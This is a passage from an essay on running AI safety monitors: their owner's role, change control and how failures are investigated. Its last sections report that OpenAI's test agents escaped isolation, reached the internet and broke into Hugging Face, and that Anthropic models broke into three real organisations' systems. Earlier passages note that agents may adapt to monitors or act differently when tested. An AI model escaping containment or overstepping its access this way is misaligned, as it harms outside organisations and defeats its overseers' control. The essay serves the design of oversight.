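Published results can look much better than results in real use because bad behaviour is more common in tests. In *StepShield* (2026), the best monitor caught 95.4 per cent of rogue behaviour by agents and raised false alarms in 5.6 per cent of harmless cases. Because 8.1 per cent of the test cases were rogue, about 60 per cent of its alerts were correct. If only one case in 1,000 were rogue, less than 2 per cent of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. A buyer who sees a figure like 60 per cent should ask how common bad behaviour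 was in the test.

The unit over which false alarms are counted also matters. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk over a whole sequence of steps, so a false alarm at any step counts. If an agent's job takes 200 harmless actions, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the monitor will interrupt about 18 per cent of jobs. The company's customers will notice the share of jobs interrupted much more than the false-alarm rate per action.

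People may stop reading alerts if there are too many. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that public-health reviewers with thousands of alerts to check every day abandoned them and looked through the data by intuition. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether a day with few alerts was calm or the system was badly calibrated. The hourly tests in the operability statement would help them tell the difference.

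Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of alerts. When the reviewer could handle 25 alerts before tiring, 57 per cent of dangerous actions got through if the system referred every action, compared with 42 per cent if it referred only the riskiest 64 per cent. The simulation used only 125 actions, and the result follows from Turan's assumption about tiredness, so the exact percentages mean little. But a company that sends more alerts to the same reviewers shouldn't assume that this makes it safer.

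The owner can look for signs that her reviewers are overloaded. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. Either could also mean that they have become more skilled, so she should plant some test cases before drawing a conclusion.

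The company can reduce the load in several ways, but each can affect the miss rate. For example, making the monitor less sensitive would normally let more destructive commands through. The owner therefore has to measure misses and false alarms at the same setting. Otherwise, the monitor might pass the test for misses at a sensitive setting and the test for false alarms at a less sensitive one, but never meet both criteria at once.

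Another option is to have a second, more expensive model check the alerts first. If it dismissed 90 per cent of the false ones, the reviewers' work would fall to about eight hours a day. But if the monitor catches 99 per cent of destructive commands and the second model wrongly dismisses 2 per cent of those, together they catch 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97 per cent. The combined system then misses about 3 per cent and fails. OpenAI's system also works in stages. Detectors that cost little to run refer suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

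Or the company could accept that the monitor won't catch everything and use it to decide what staff read first. A detector in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) flagged 10 per cent of agents' runs, including 72 per cent of those in which the agent falsely claimed success. Half of its flags were wrong. A detector this accurate would help someone with time to read a tenth of the runs, but a monitor that has to halt 99 per cent of destructive commands would need to catch far more.

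### What a passed test can't show

As with the misuse classifier, the result applies only to commands like the ones tested. If all 299 commands delete files, but most damage in practice comes from agents that overwrite records with wrong information, a monitor with a perfect score could still miss most real cases. Kaur shows that a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use unless the tester assumes some link between the test results and that rate.

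Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. But most of the real requests were ordinary, so the test sets might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

The owner can at least write her assumption into the operability statement, for example that deletion, overwriting and wrongly changed permissions cover nearly all the ways an agent could destroy data. She can then check it by having people read a sample of the actions that the monitor allowed. How much they find depends on the sample size. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that an audit will recognise a new type of failure once it appears ten times. If so, reading 10,000 actions would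 have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a particular type only if it made up at least 0.16 per cent of actions, or about 1,600 a day at this company. Destructive commands that occurred only 50 times a year could go unnoticed for a long time.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) measured how changing an agent's model affects monitors that detect the agent's failures. When the main monitor was calibrated on one model and used on another, with the same task and tools, it scored 0.527, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also raised false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it scored 0.885. The experiment used fairly small models and ordinary failures, so it may not predict how much worse a monitor of destructive commands would perform after such a change. The result is still a good reason to repeat the test before the company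 changes the agents' model.

The calculation also assumes that nobody deliberately chooses commands that the monitor is likely to miss. This assumption fails if an attacker learns from each failed attempt or an agent adapts when the monitor stops it.

Companies often hire experts to attack their safeguards. Kaur argues that an expert who tries 100 things, each in response to the last, has run one trial rather than 100. If five independent teams each spend a week trying to get a destructive command past the monitor, and all fail, the same method as before lets the owner be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 45 per cent of such campaigns would succeed. She would need 299 separate failed campaigns to lower that bound to 1 per cent, and no company is likely to pay for that many.

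She can learn more from five campaigns if she knows how good the teams are. Kaur recommends first trying the same methods on a system with a known weakness. If the teams can't beat a monitor that the owner has deliberately weakened, their failure to beat the real one is very little evidence that it works. A week of failure against the real one is much better evidence if they beat the weakened one within a day. Even then, a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so the company should keep the backups and the limits on what agents can change.

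## Appointing the owner and running the role

The company's operability statement sets out what the shift manager should do when the monitor fails. The company also appoints an engineer to find out when the monitor has failed. Before she starts, it should write down which decisions she may make. Otherwise, she won't know the limits of her authority until she disagrees with a product manager.

### The appointment document

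One page is usually enough. For the monitor's owner, it might contain the following:

| Item | Entry for the monitor's owner |
|---|---|
| Function | Halting an agent before it destroys or corrupts a customer's data, from the moment a command leaves the agent until the agent has stopped |
| Decisions she takes alone | Approving or refusing changes to the monitor, its settings and its tests; ordering an extra test; declaring the monitor inoperable |
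| Stopping the agents | When she declares the monitor inoperable, the shift manager removes the agents' permission to delete or overwrite data within 30 minutes; if he doesn't answer within ten, she removes it herself |
| Data and staff | Access to all commands, alerts, test results and release plans; a test engineer for two days a week; enough computing power to run a full test on any day |
| Deputy | A named engineer who does the job every fourth week and whenever she is away |
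| Route past her manager | The accountable executive, within an hour; the board's risk committee if the executive overrules her |
| What she answers for | Her own decisions, the agreed checks, following up warnings and reporting what she finds |
| What she doesn't answer for | Staff or money she asked for and didn't get; uses of the monitor that colleagues hid from her; an executive's decision to overrule her |

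The owner can declare the monitor inoperable, a power the nuclear engineers did not have. Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), which guides inspectors at American reactors, engineers may write the evaluation of a doubtful pump, but the senior reactor operator on shift "makes the call". This suits a reactor because the operator has passed examinations on it. The company's shift manager has probably never studied how a classifier fails. If the decision were his, he would rely on the owner's opinion anyway, and he would be easier than the owner for a worried product manager to persuade.

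The drawback is that an engineer who rarely talks to customers can interrupt their work. The company limits the damage by agreeing beforehand what happens when she uses this power. Software companies already do something similar. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives rules for an online game that teams at other companies can copy. If the target is for 99.9 per cent of requests to succeed, and the game receives a million requests in four weeks, the team has a budget of 1,000 errors. Once the game exceeds that budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the game is back on target. The chief technology officer settles any dispute about the figures.

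The company should copy the advance agreement in Thurgood's policy but not its budget for failures. Failed requests in a game all matter about equally, whereas a single missed command could delete a hospital's records. Thurgood's policy also lets people keep playing while changes are frozen, but the company has to stop the agents from doing harm in the meantime.

Some reliability policies are more lenient still. In an example from Google Cloud, one outage uses up 70 per cent of a 30-day error budget. If the engineers judge that this kind of fault is rare enough, or that they have dealt with it adequately, the policy requires nothing further. It deliberately favours faster development, which is reasonable when a failure means people have to reload a page, but a policy for a safeguard should favour reliability over speed.

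The last two rows of the table matter because "owner" can come to mean the person who gets blamed for everything. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* divides responsibility for each model among several named people. The owner is responsible for ensuring that somebody monitors the model's performance, that it has had the right validation, and that the bank's records describe it accurately. Developers are responsible for building and testing the model to the bank's standards. Users are responsible for using the model only for its intended purpose and allowing for its known limitations.

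Elsewhere the Prudential Regulation Authority describes the owner more broadly, as the person accountable for a model's "development, implementation and use". An engineer who accepted that definition could be held accountable for a colleague who ignored her warnings. The narrower list is a better basis for an appointment, together with a standard of care like the "reasonable steps" that British banks' senior managers must take.

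### Inside or outside the product team

An owner on the product team hears about a planned change weeks before anyone writes it down, but she shares the team's deadline, and her manager may have promised the launch to a customer. The Department of Energy faced a similar choice about where to place its engineers and put them outside operations but inside line management.

At British banks, a model's owner may also be its developer or user, because different people validate the model. The validators must be independent of both the developers and the owner, and must have access to the board when they have concerns. The banks must also show that the validators report to different managers. These principles apply only to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023).

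The company could choose the monitor's owner from the team that works on it and have someone outside the team check her work. An outside owner makes more sense for a component that several products share, such as the command feed, because an engineer on one product team may neglect the other products.

American supervisors are less strict about reporting lines. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), which replaced the supervisors' 2011 guidance, calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise and independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. But it also says that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the structure of the organisation.

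A friend at the next desk might do an excellent review, but an outsider can check who reports to whom in a minute, whereas judging rigour means redoing some of the work. The company should therefore insist on a separate reporting line and also sample the checker's reviews. Its adoption of the American idea would be voluntary, because the guidance isn't enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI. The supervisors plan to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG (2026).

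The owner needs a checker partly because she will sometimes have to judge her own earlier approvals. Skitka's experiment with pairs of students suggests that a second person who merely watches the same screen adds little, so the checker needs separate tasks and time to do them.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety System Oversight Functional Area Qualification Standard* (2021) shows what those tasks could be. To qualify, a federal oversight engineer had to do parts of the job as well as answer questions about it. For example, she had to review a contractor's written evaluation of whether a system was operable, assess the paperwork for a repair or test, and observe work such as troubleshooting or a test after maintenance.

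The monitor's checker could spend a day each month on similar work. He could rerun a random tenth of the test commands, read one decision in which the owner accepted a doubtful result, and trace one change from request to release. One checker could cover several safeguards, as some federal engineers do. One person can stop the agents, but a second, the checker, should have to agree before they get their permission back.

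### How many systems one person can own

The number of systems an owner can look after depends mainly on how often they change. Suppose a system takes 6 hours a week even when nothing changes, and each change takes another 12 hours. With *c* changes a week, the work is:

hours a week = 6 + 12*c*

A system with four changes a year has *c* = 4/52, so it takes about 7 hours a week. One that changes twice a week takes 6 + 24 = 30 hours. An engineer with 35 hours a week for the role could cover five systems of the first kind but only one of the second. If a system changes more than about 2.4 times a week, the engineer could not cover it alone.

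Five slow-changing systems may still be too many for one owner, because changes don't arrive evenly. Routine work on the five takes 30 hours a week, which leaves her 5 hours for changes. If the company replaces the agents' model and all five systems need retesting, the 60 hours of retesting would take her twelve weeks. With three systems, she would have 17 hours a week for changes and could do the 36 hours of retesting in just over two weeks. A company that expects a new model every few months should probably give her three.

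The company could also reduce the work on the monitor that changes twice a week. Combining the two changes into one weekly release would cut the work from 30 hours to 18, if the combined release took no longer to test than a single change. But if the new version did worse, the owner would have to work out which change caused it. Automating the tests might cut each change from 12 hours to 4, bringing the total to 14 and letting her cover two such systems. She would still have to read the results herself, since noticing something odd in them is much of the reason for having an owner.

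### The weekly work

Of the 6 hours of routine work, the owner might spend one checking the command counts and the hourly halt tests, two reading actions that the monitor allowed, one with the people who review alerts, one on planned changes and one writing up what she found.

She looks for trends as well as failures. If the monitor's miss rate has risen for four months but is still under the limit, she should find out why before it exceeds the limit. Repeated fixes are another warning. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider whether recurring adjustments for the same limitation mean that the model's design is flawed. If the owner has made the monitor more sensitive three times because it keeps missing commands that overwrite databases, the monitor probably needs retraining.

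### Approving changes

Most of the owner's job concerns change because, according to Thurgood's policy, changes account for roughly 70 per cent of outages. The company could set up its release software to reject any change to the monitor that the owner or her deputy hasn't approved. This is more reliable than asking busy programmers to remember to get approval.

The owner needs to see changes to the blocking threshold, the log format, the agents' model and the type of server, as well as new versions of the monitor's code, because any of these can affect whether the monitor works. A full test takes her 12 hours, which is too long for a corrected spelling mistake, so the company needs written criteria for which changes require one. Retraining always should, because it can affect how the monitor treats commands that nobody meant to change. The team that wants to release a change shouldn't decide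 whether it is minor.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the monitor misses 0.1 per cent of destructive commands, and each of ten updates raises the miss rate by 0.04 percentage points. A test of 628 commands could not detect any one of these steps. After the tenth update, the miss rate is 0.5 per cent, and the monitor's chance of passing the monthly test, which allows two misses, has fallen from about 97 per cent to 39 per cent. She should therefore compare each new version with the one the company first approved, as well as the previous one. British banks have to test for material changes that build up in models that adapt by themselves. They run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with what happened.

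Supplier changes are harder to control because the owner can't refuse an update to a model that runs on the supplier's computers. British banks must confirm that a supplier has validated its model to the bank's own standards, and must keep monitoring the model using their own results. The Federal Reserve notes that suppliers might not share their code, data or methods. A contract for a fixed version should therefore also require the supplier to give both the owner and the purchasing department a month's notice of any change.

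Some changes can't wait for a full test. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in the monitor, leaving it open may be worse than installing an untested repair. The American guidance allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank looks more closely at the model's limitations, warns the people concerned, and considers controls such as limits on use. Similarly, the deputy could approve the repair before it is fully tested and have the shift manager restrict the agents until the tests are finished.

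### When a result is doubtful

In the monthly test of 628 commands, the monitor misses three, one more than the limit. The owner reviews them and suspects that one was harmless and mislabeled. The owner could easily remove that command and call the test a pass.

The owner should treat the monitor as having failed while she investigates. The NRC treats a reactor's safety equipment as either operable or inoperable when the plant needs it, with no indeterminate state, so somebody has to decide. It also doesn't accept retesting equipment until it passes, unless somebody has found and corrected the cause of the earlier failure. If the label was wrong, the owner corrects it, asks the checker to confirm the correction, and runs one new test with fresh commands. She needs the checker's confirmation because she would like the monitor to pass.

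The NRC's standard is "reasonable assurance", which operators may still have when the chance of failure has increased somewhat. The monitor's owner should likewise be able to accept a strange reading if she has a good explanation for it. She should write the explanation in enough detail for another engineer to follow, possibly after an accident.

The company might keep using a system whose safety is in doubt if it adds a temporary precaution, such as having a person approve every deletion. The NRC advises that such measures be simple, documented and not too burdensome for operators. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants exceptions to the rules on using a model to be temporary and supported by senior managers. The company should set an end date for each temporary measure, because staff get used to workarounds and people are reluctant to reopen an argument that seems settled.

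### Recording disagreement

The owner and a product manager will sometimes interpret the same test result differently. When they do, each writes a few lines on what they think, what evidence they have and what would change their mind. The person who decides signs the record, gives a reason and sets a date to review the decision. If the disagreement is about whether the monitor works, the restriction on the agents stays in place until that person has decided.

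NRC staff who disagree with an agency decision have several formal routes, including a "non-concurrence" process. When regional and headquarters staff disagree about whether equipment is operable, the regional administrator or a delegate decides. The company also needs one person who can settle disagreements. In Thurgood's policy, this is the chief technology officer, but a chief technology officer who is also responsible for the launch might be a poor choice here. An executive who isn't responsible for the launch would be better.

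An NRC inspector who challenges an operator's decision should bring credible technical evidence that the operator hasn't already considered. This keeps people from repeating the same argument every week. That standard would be too strict for someone who has just noticed a problem with an AI monitor, because the first sign may be only an odd pattern in the scores. The owner should be able to order an extra test on a suspicion, but should need better evidence to reopen a decision the executive has made.

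### A degraded monitor from first warning to repair

The monitor runs on a base model that the company rents from a supplier, and it halts any command that scores above 0.8. Every morning the owner sends it the same 300 test commands, and one Tuesday the results change.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 08:40 | The monitor halts every destructive test command, but its scores for commands that overwrite databases have dropped from about 0.95 to 0.85 | The owner decides to investigate at once |
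| 08:55 | She finds a new version number in the supplier's replies; nobody has tested the monitor with that version | The owner declares the monitor inoperable |
| 09:05 | The agents lose permission to delete or overwrite data but can still draft changes for a person to approve | The shift manager, following the operability statement |
| 09:40 | A product manager asks for the permission back because the monitor hasn't missed anything | The executive keeps the restriction and records both views |
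| 14:00 | The monitor misses nine of 628 new test commands, all of which overwrite data | The owner records a failed test |
| 16:30 | The supplier offers to restore the old version for 60 days; the team suggests making the monitor more sensitive instead | The owner chooses the old version, because greater sensitivity would cause too many false alarms |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | With the old version, the monitor misses one of another 628 new commands and raises false alarms on 0.07 per cent of harmless ones | The owner and the checker agree that it meets its criteria |
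| 10:30 | The hourly halt test passes and the agents get their permission back | The shift manager, after both have signed |

The hardest decision was at 08:55, when the monitor hadn't yet missed a command. The supplier had replaced the model the monitor runs on, so the earlier tests were of a different monitor. Reactor staff may presume that equipment is still operable until they find a problem that would substantially affect its function. That presumption makes sense for a pump that hasn't changed since yesterday, but someone who applied it here might have let the agents carry on until the afternoon. For a learned subsystem, the presumption should end as soon as anyone changes a part that the tests covered.

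The owner might have been wrong. If the new version had passed at 14:00, customers would have lost five hours of automatic deletions unnecessarily. The company should expect some false alarms and shouldn't penalize her for them, or next time she may wait for the afternoon's results before acting.

The product manager's request was also reasonable, because he had customers waiting, but he wasn't the right person to decide. The executive could weigh the delay against the risk, and the customers could still approve urgent deletions themselves.

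After the permission is restored, the owner still has to check what the agents did under the new version. The supplier had switched to it at about two in the morning, and the agents took roughly 300,000 actions before the shift manager restricted them. The owner runs those actions through the restored version and finds 38 that it would have halted but the new one allowed. The reviewers check all 38 and find them harmless. This is only weak evidence that the new version was safe, because with about 50 destructive commands a year, the company would expect one during only about one such night in 25.

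The executive then has 60 days to decide what to do when the old version disappears. The team can retrain the monitor for the new version, or the company can pay another supplier. The owner can recommend either, but the executive controls the budget.

### Handing over

The owner will eventually leave and take some of what she knows with her. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2003) made the system engineer responsible for keeping her system's documents complete, accurate and up to date. This work is tedious and mostly benefits somebody else, so the company has to give the owner time for it.

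British banks should document how they developed a model well enough for an independent expert to understand it and reproduce its results. The company can test a handover the same way, by asking the new owner to reproduce last month's miss rate from the outgoing owner's records alone. If the new owner gets a different figure, the outgoing owner can explain the difference before leaving.

The outgoing owner will know things that aren't in the records, such as which supplier engineer answers the phone or which readings she has never quite trusted. She and her successor could overlap for four weeks. He watches her decide on one change, then decides on the next while she watches. At the end, she signs a short statement of the monitor's condition, including its known weaknesses, temporary exceptions and unresolved disagreements. The company then replaces her name with his on the list of owners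 and in the release software.

If the owner leaves suddenly, her deputy takes over. A British bank has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a new senior manager, but a monitor that changes twice a week would go through 24 changes in that time. If the deputy has gone too, nobody can approve changes to the monitor, so the release software blocks them all. The agents' work will still change while the monitor stays the same, so the company should restrict the agents if it can't appoint a qualified person within, say, two weeks.

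### Signs that the role exists only on paper

An auditor can find most of the signs in an afternoon. U.S. Department of Energy assessors use a similar approach at nuclear sites. They interview the system's engineer, read her notebooks and reports on the system's health, look for evidence that she reviewed and agreed to design changes, and compare the equipment with its documents. Their checklist shows what experienced assessors think is worth asking, but it doesn't show that sites with good answers have fewer failures.

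The clearest sign that an owner holds the role in name only is that she learns about changes after they are released. The auditor can check this by comparing the approval and release times of the last twenty changes to the monitor. One late approval might be for an emergency repair, but if the owner approved six of the changes the day after they went live, other people are making the decisions.

An owner who has never refused a change is more of a concern the more changes she has reviewed. Suppose one change in 20 deserves refusal. A careful owner would then have about an 81 per cent chance of refusing none in a year with four changes, but only about half of 1 per cent in a year with 104. Even then, she may have done her job well, because a team that consults her early may drop its bad ideas before asking for approval. The auditor should therefore also count the changes that the team altered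 or withdrew after she commented.

An auditor can spot stale test results by comparing the version in the test record with the version now in use. They are easy to miss by age alone, since a three-week-old result may be fine for a monitor that hasn't changed, but yesterday's is out of date if the team released a new version this morning. Two reports with the same wording are also worth a closer look, as at Livermore.

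To find vacant posts, the auditor can compare the list of owners with the staff directory. She may find an owner who left in March, a deputy who has never covered a week, or one engineer listed for nine safeguards. On the figures above, nine slow-changing safeguards would take about 62 hours a week, so most of that work can't be happening.

Exceptions that never expire are another bad sign. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines exceptions to include models that stay in use despite persistently failing their performance measures. A company that has extended a "temporary" exception for the monitor five times has adopted a lower standard without admitting it. The executive should either approve that standard openly or fund the repair.

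The checker's role can also come to exist in name only. The Department of Energy's assessors ask whether the federal office has set a minimum interval for checking each system, and whether anyone follows up what its engineers find. If the company's checker has agreed with the owner forty times in a row, the checker may have stopped looking closely, or the owner may be doing the job well. To help tell which, the auditor could plant a mistake in a practice file, such as a test of the wrong version, and see whether the checker notices.

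The company should also practise stopping the agents. Twice a year, without warning, the owner could declare a test copy of the monitor inoperable and time how long the shift manager takes to restrict the test agents. If he has to look up who she is or can't find the command, the authority in her appointment document isn't yet much use.

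## When a safety function fails: finding causes without misplacing blame

Suppose the shift manager can't find the command, and by the time he does, an agent has wiped a hospital's appointment records. People will call the monitor's owner first, because her name is on the document that assigned her the role. She will probably know more about the failure than anyone else, but she is also the easiest person to blame, whether or not she could have prevented it.

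### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full force. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish borrowed the term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. EPIC, a network of ethnographers, points out that while the car's crumple zone protects a person, the moral one protects the technology at the expense of "the nearest human operator".

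One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice flying by hand at high altitude. Investigators who stop at "pilot error" will not ask who decided how much practice the pilots got.

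A safeguard's owner has more time than those pilots did. She can order tests and refuse changes for months before anything goes wrong, so it is often fair to ask what she did in that time. But if a company gives her the title without the staff or authority, it has created a moral crumple zone in advance. The appointment document protects her only if it lists what she isn't accountable for and the people investigating the failure read that list.

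### The case for a "just culture"

If a monitor stopped working because an engineer changed the log format, that engineer may be the only person who knows the cause. If he expects to lose his job, he has a good reason to keep quiet. The psychologist James Reason and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker have argued for a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but still answer for reckless or malicious acts.

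In 2001, for example, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers had to report incidents but could do so confidentially and without penalty if they reported within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents or deliberate harm. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents surely hadn't increased that much, so controllers must have left many unreported before the change. The figures don't show whether flying became safer afterwards, because that depends on what people did with the reports.

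But someone who is never held accountable may neglect problems she already knows about. If the monitor's owner skipped the monthly test five times because she found it boring, thanking her for her honesty would not be enough. Her colleagues would notice the lack of consequences, and some might start skipping tests too.

Reason suggested a "substitution test" for telling these cases apart. Would another competent person, with the same training and in the same situation, have done the same thing? If so, replacing the person will probably achieve little. This test is largely compatible with Thompson's view, described earlier, that "someone else would have done it" is no excuse. It mainly helps to show whether the situation caused the mistake, and Thompson would then ask who was responsible for the situation. If any engineer would have skipped a 12-hour test in a week with no spare time, the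 next person to question is the executive who set the workload.

Dekker adds that people spend too much effort on where to draw the line between honest and reckless mistakes, and too little on who draws it. A manager who refused to pay for a test engineer shouldn't decide whether the owner was reckless.

### Two inquiries instead of one

Aviation separates the search for causes from the decision about punishment. Under international rules, accident investigators' only purpose is to prevent another accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board can't fine or prosecute anyone, and lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Police and regulators can still act, but they have to make their own case.

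The United States also protects people who report minor violations. Pilots can send a confidential report to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will normally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned.

An AI company could copy most of this. After the hospital loses its records, one person investigates and publishes the causes inside the company. Anything staff tell this investigator stays out of their personnel files. If a manager thinks someone was reckless, a second person examines that question using logs, approvals and test records, but not the interviews. The company can exclude sabotage and deliberate concealment from this protection, as long as it says so before the interviews begin.

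The arrangement has drawbacks. The second inquiry repeats some of the work, and it may fail to prove something that everyone already knows from the first. A company also can't promise that a court won't demand its interview notes, so it shouldn't tell staff that their statements will always stay secret. If an engineer is still approving unsafe changes, her manager should take away that power at once and settle the question of fault later.

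### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

The safety function was to detect a person in the car's path and brake in time. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing how it classified her and never predicted her path correctly. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to keep the car from overreacting to false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. That left Vasquez,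 who was looking at her phone, as the main protection.

The US National Transportation Safety Board named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Arizona. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators poorly, and doing too little to prevent the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash. It could have reviewed video of its operators but rarely did, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The board also criticised Arizona's weak oversight.

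Prosecutors considered the narrower question of criminal liability. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame. She could have braked, and the board thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. But she had no say over the braking delay, the Volvo system or the size of the crew. Criminal law dealt with only one of the causes the board had found, her inattention.

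A named owner could plausibly have changed this result, though that is an inference. Someone who answered for "noticing a person and braking in time" would have had reason to object when Uber removed the second operator from a car whose factory braking was off, even if each decision seemed tolerable to the people who made it. The owner would also have needed the power to refuse. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager at Uber, emailed executives and lawyers to warn that the cars kept having accidents, as the news site The Information reported later that year, but he couldn't take the cars off the road.

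### Boeing and the technical pilot

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor sent false readings to software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft lacked a safety function to prevent one faulty sensor from causing this.

Many people at Boeing knew something about MCAS. In 2015, one of the engineers who designed it asked whether a single sensor failure could make it malfunction, according to a later investigation by a US House committee. In 2016, the engineers made it much more powerful at low speeds, but the technical pilots, who handled manuals and training, were still working from the earlier, weaker version. So was the group at the Federal Aviation Administration that decided what pilots had to learn.

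An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The documentation on MCAS was so scattered that an outsider would have struggled to see what the software could do. The House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness, and the regulator's weak oversight. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS out of sight, because it had promised airlines that pilots wouldn't need expensive simulator training for the new model.

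Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, was the only person to stand trial. In November 2016 he saw MCAS behave unexpectedly in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he then knowingly hid the change so that Boeing could avoid the training. His lawyers replied that the engineers hadn't told him about the change and that the government wanted a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all four remaining charges after deliberating for less than two hours.

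An acquittal means the prosecution failed to prove its case. It doesn't establish that Forkner behaved well or that nobody was at fault. Boeing had agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge, and a judge dismissed that charge in 2025 after a further agreement. Even convicting Forkner would have explained little about why MCAS relied on one sensor, since that wasn't his decision.

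MCAS is probably the clearest example of a function that needed an owner, in the sense used here. A different group held each of the useful facts. One engineer who had to understand the whole function could plausibly have connected the question about the sensor with the increase in power, and told the people who wrote the manuals. Again, this is an inference, and it assumes that her managers would have let her delay the aircraft. If they hadn't, she might have ended up in Forkner's position.

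### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The AI incidents of 2026 are less settled than these cases, and much of the evidence comes from the companies involved. In OpenAI's case, the failed safety function was the isolation of models under test. OpenAI dates the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face reported publicly on 16 July that it had found the intrusion. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led the company to discover its part in it.

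The two companies connected the events on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had found some Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. OpenAI told the public the next day, soon after it understood what had happened, but detection had taken about a week and partly depended on the victim.

OpenAI's best opportunity to prevent the intrusion came in early July. On the 5th, its staff discovered that agents had taken control of a service that supplied software to the test environment. The staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known holes. The company restarted its cybersecurity tests on the 7th, and within a day agents had reached the public internet by another route.

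The decision to restart was a judgement about operability, much like putting a repaired pump back into service. An owner of the isolation function could plausibly have delayed the restart. She would have had reason to connect the takeover with the unauthorised internet access that another team had seen in May, and to insist that someone try to break out of the rebuilt environment before the tests resumed. It is much less certain that this would have stopped the intrusion, because the agents used previously unknown flaws. Both conclusions are inferences from OpenAI's account.

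OpenAI says that its current monitor, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the people on call had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, so an earlier warning might not have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI's report attributes the incident to unexpected cooperation between agents, unknown software flaws and indirect routes to the internet, and blames no individual. According to coverage of the report, OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) as much as of security. Leaving out the names of on-call staff is consistent with a just culture. It is less clear why outsiders shouldn't learn which post had the authority to restart the tests.

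At OpenAI's request, two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. That excludes the signs in May, the June alert and the discovery on 5 July, which reveal the most about who knew what. OpenAI is reviewing its own response separately. Investigators need to be able to trace causes back as far as necessary, so the organisation under review shouldn't decide how far back they look.

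OpenAI has since changed some roles. Its new protocol will define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify the people affected and approve a restart. OpenAI is right to settle these decisions beforehand. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if the people alerted don't answer. The published plan describes roles only at the level of teams, so it leaves open whether one person will keep track of the isolation function between emergencies.

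### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that people had set up wrongly, the Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the public disclosure.

The safety function that failed was again meant to keep a test away from outsiders' systems, but this failure was more ordinary. OpenAI's agents got through barriers that its engineers trusted, whereas a misconfigured test may never have had the intended barrier.

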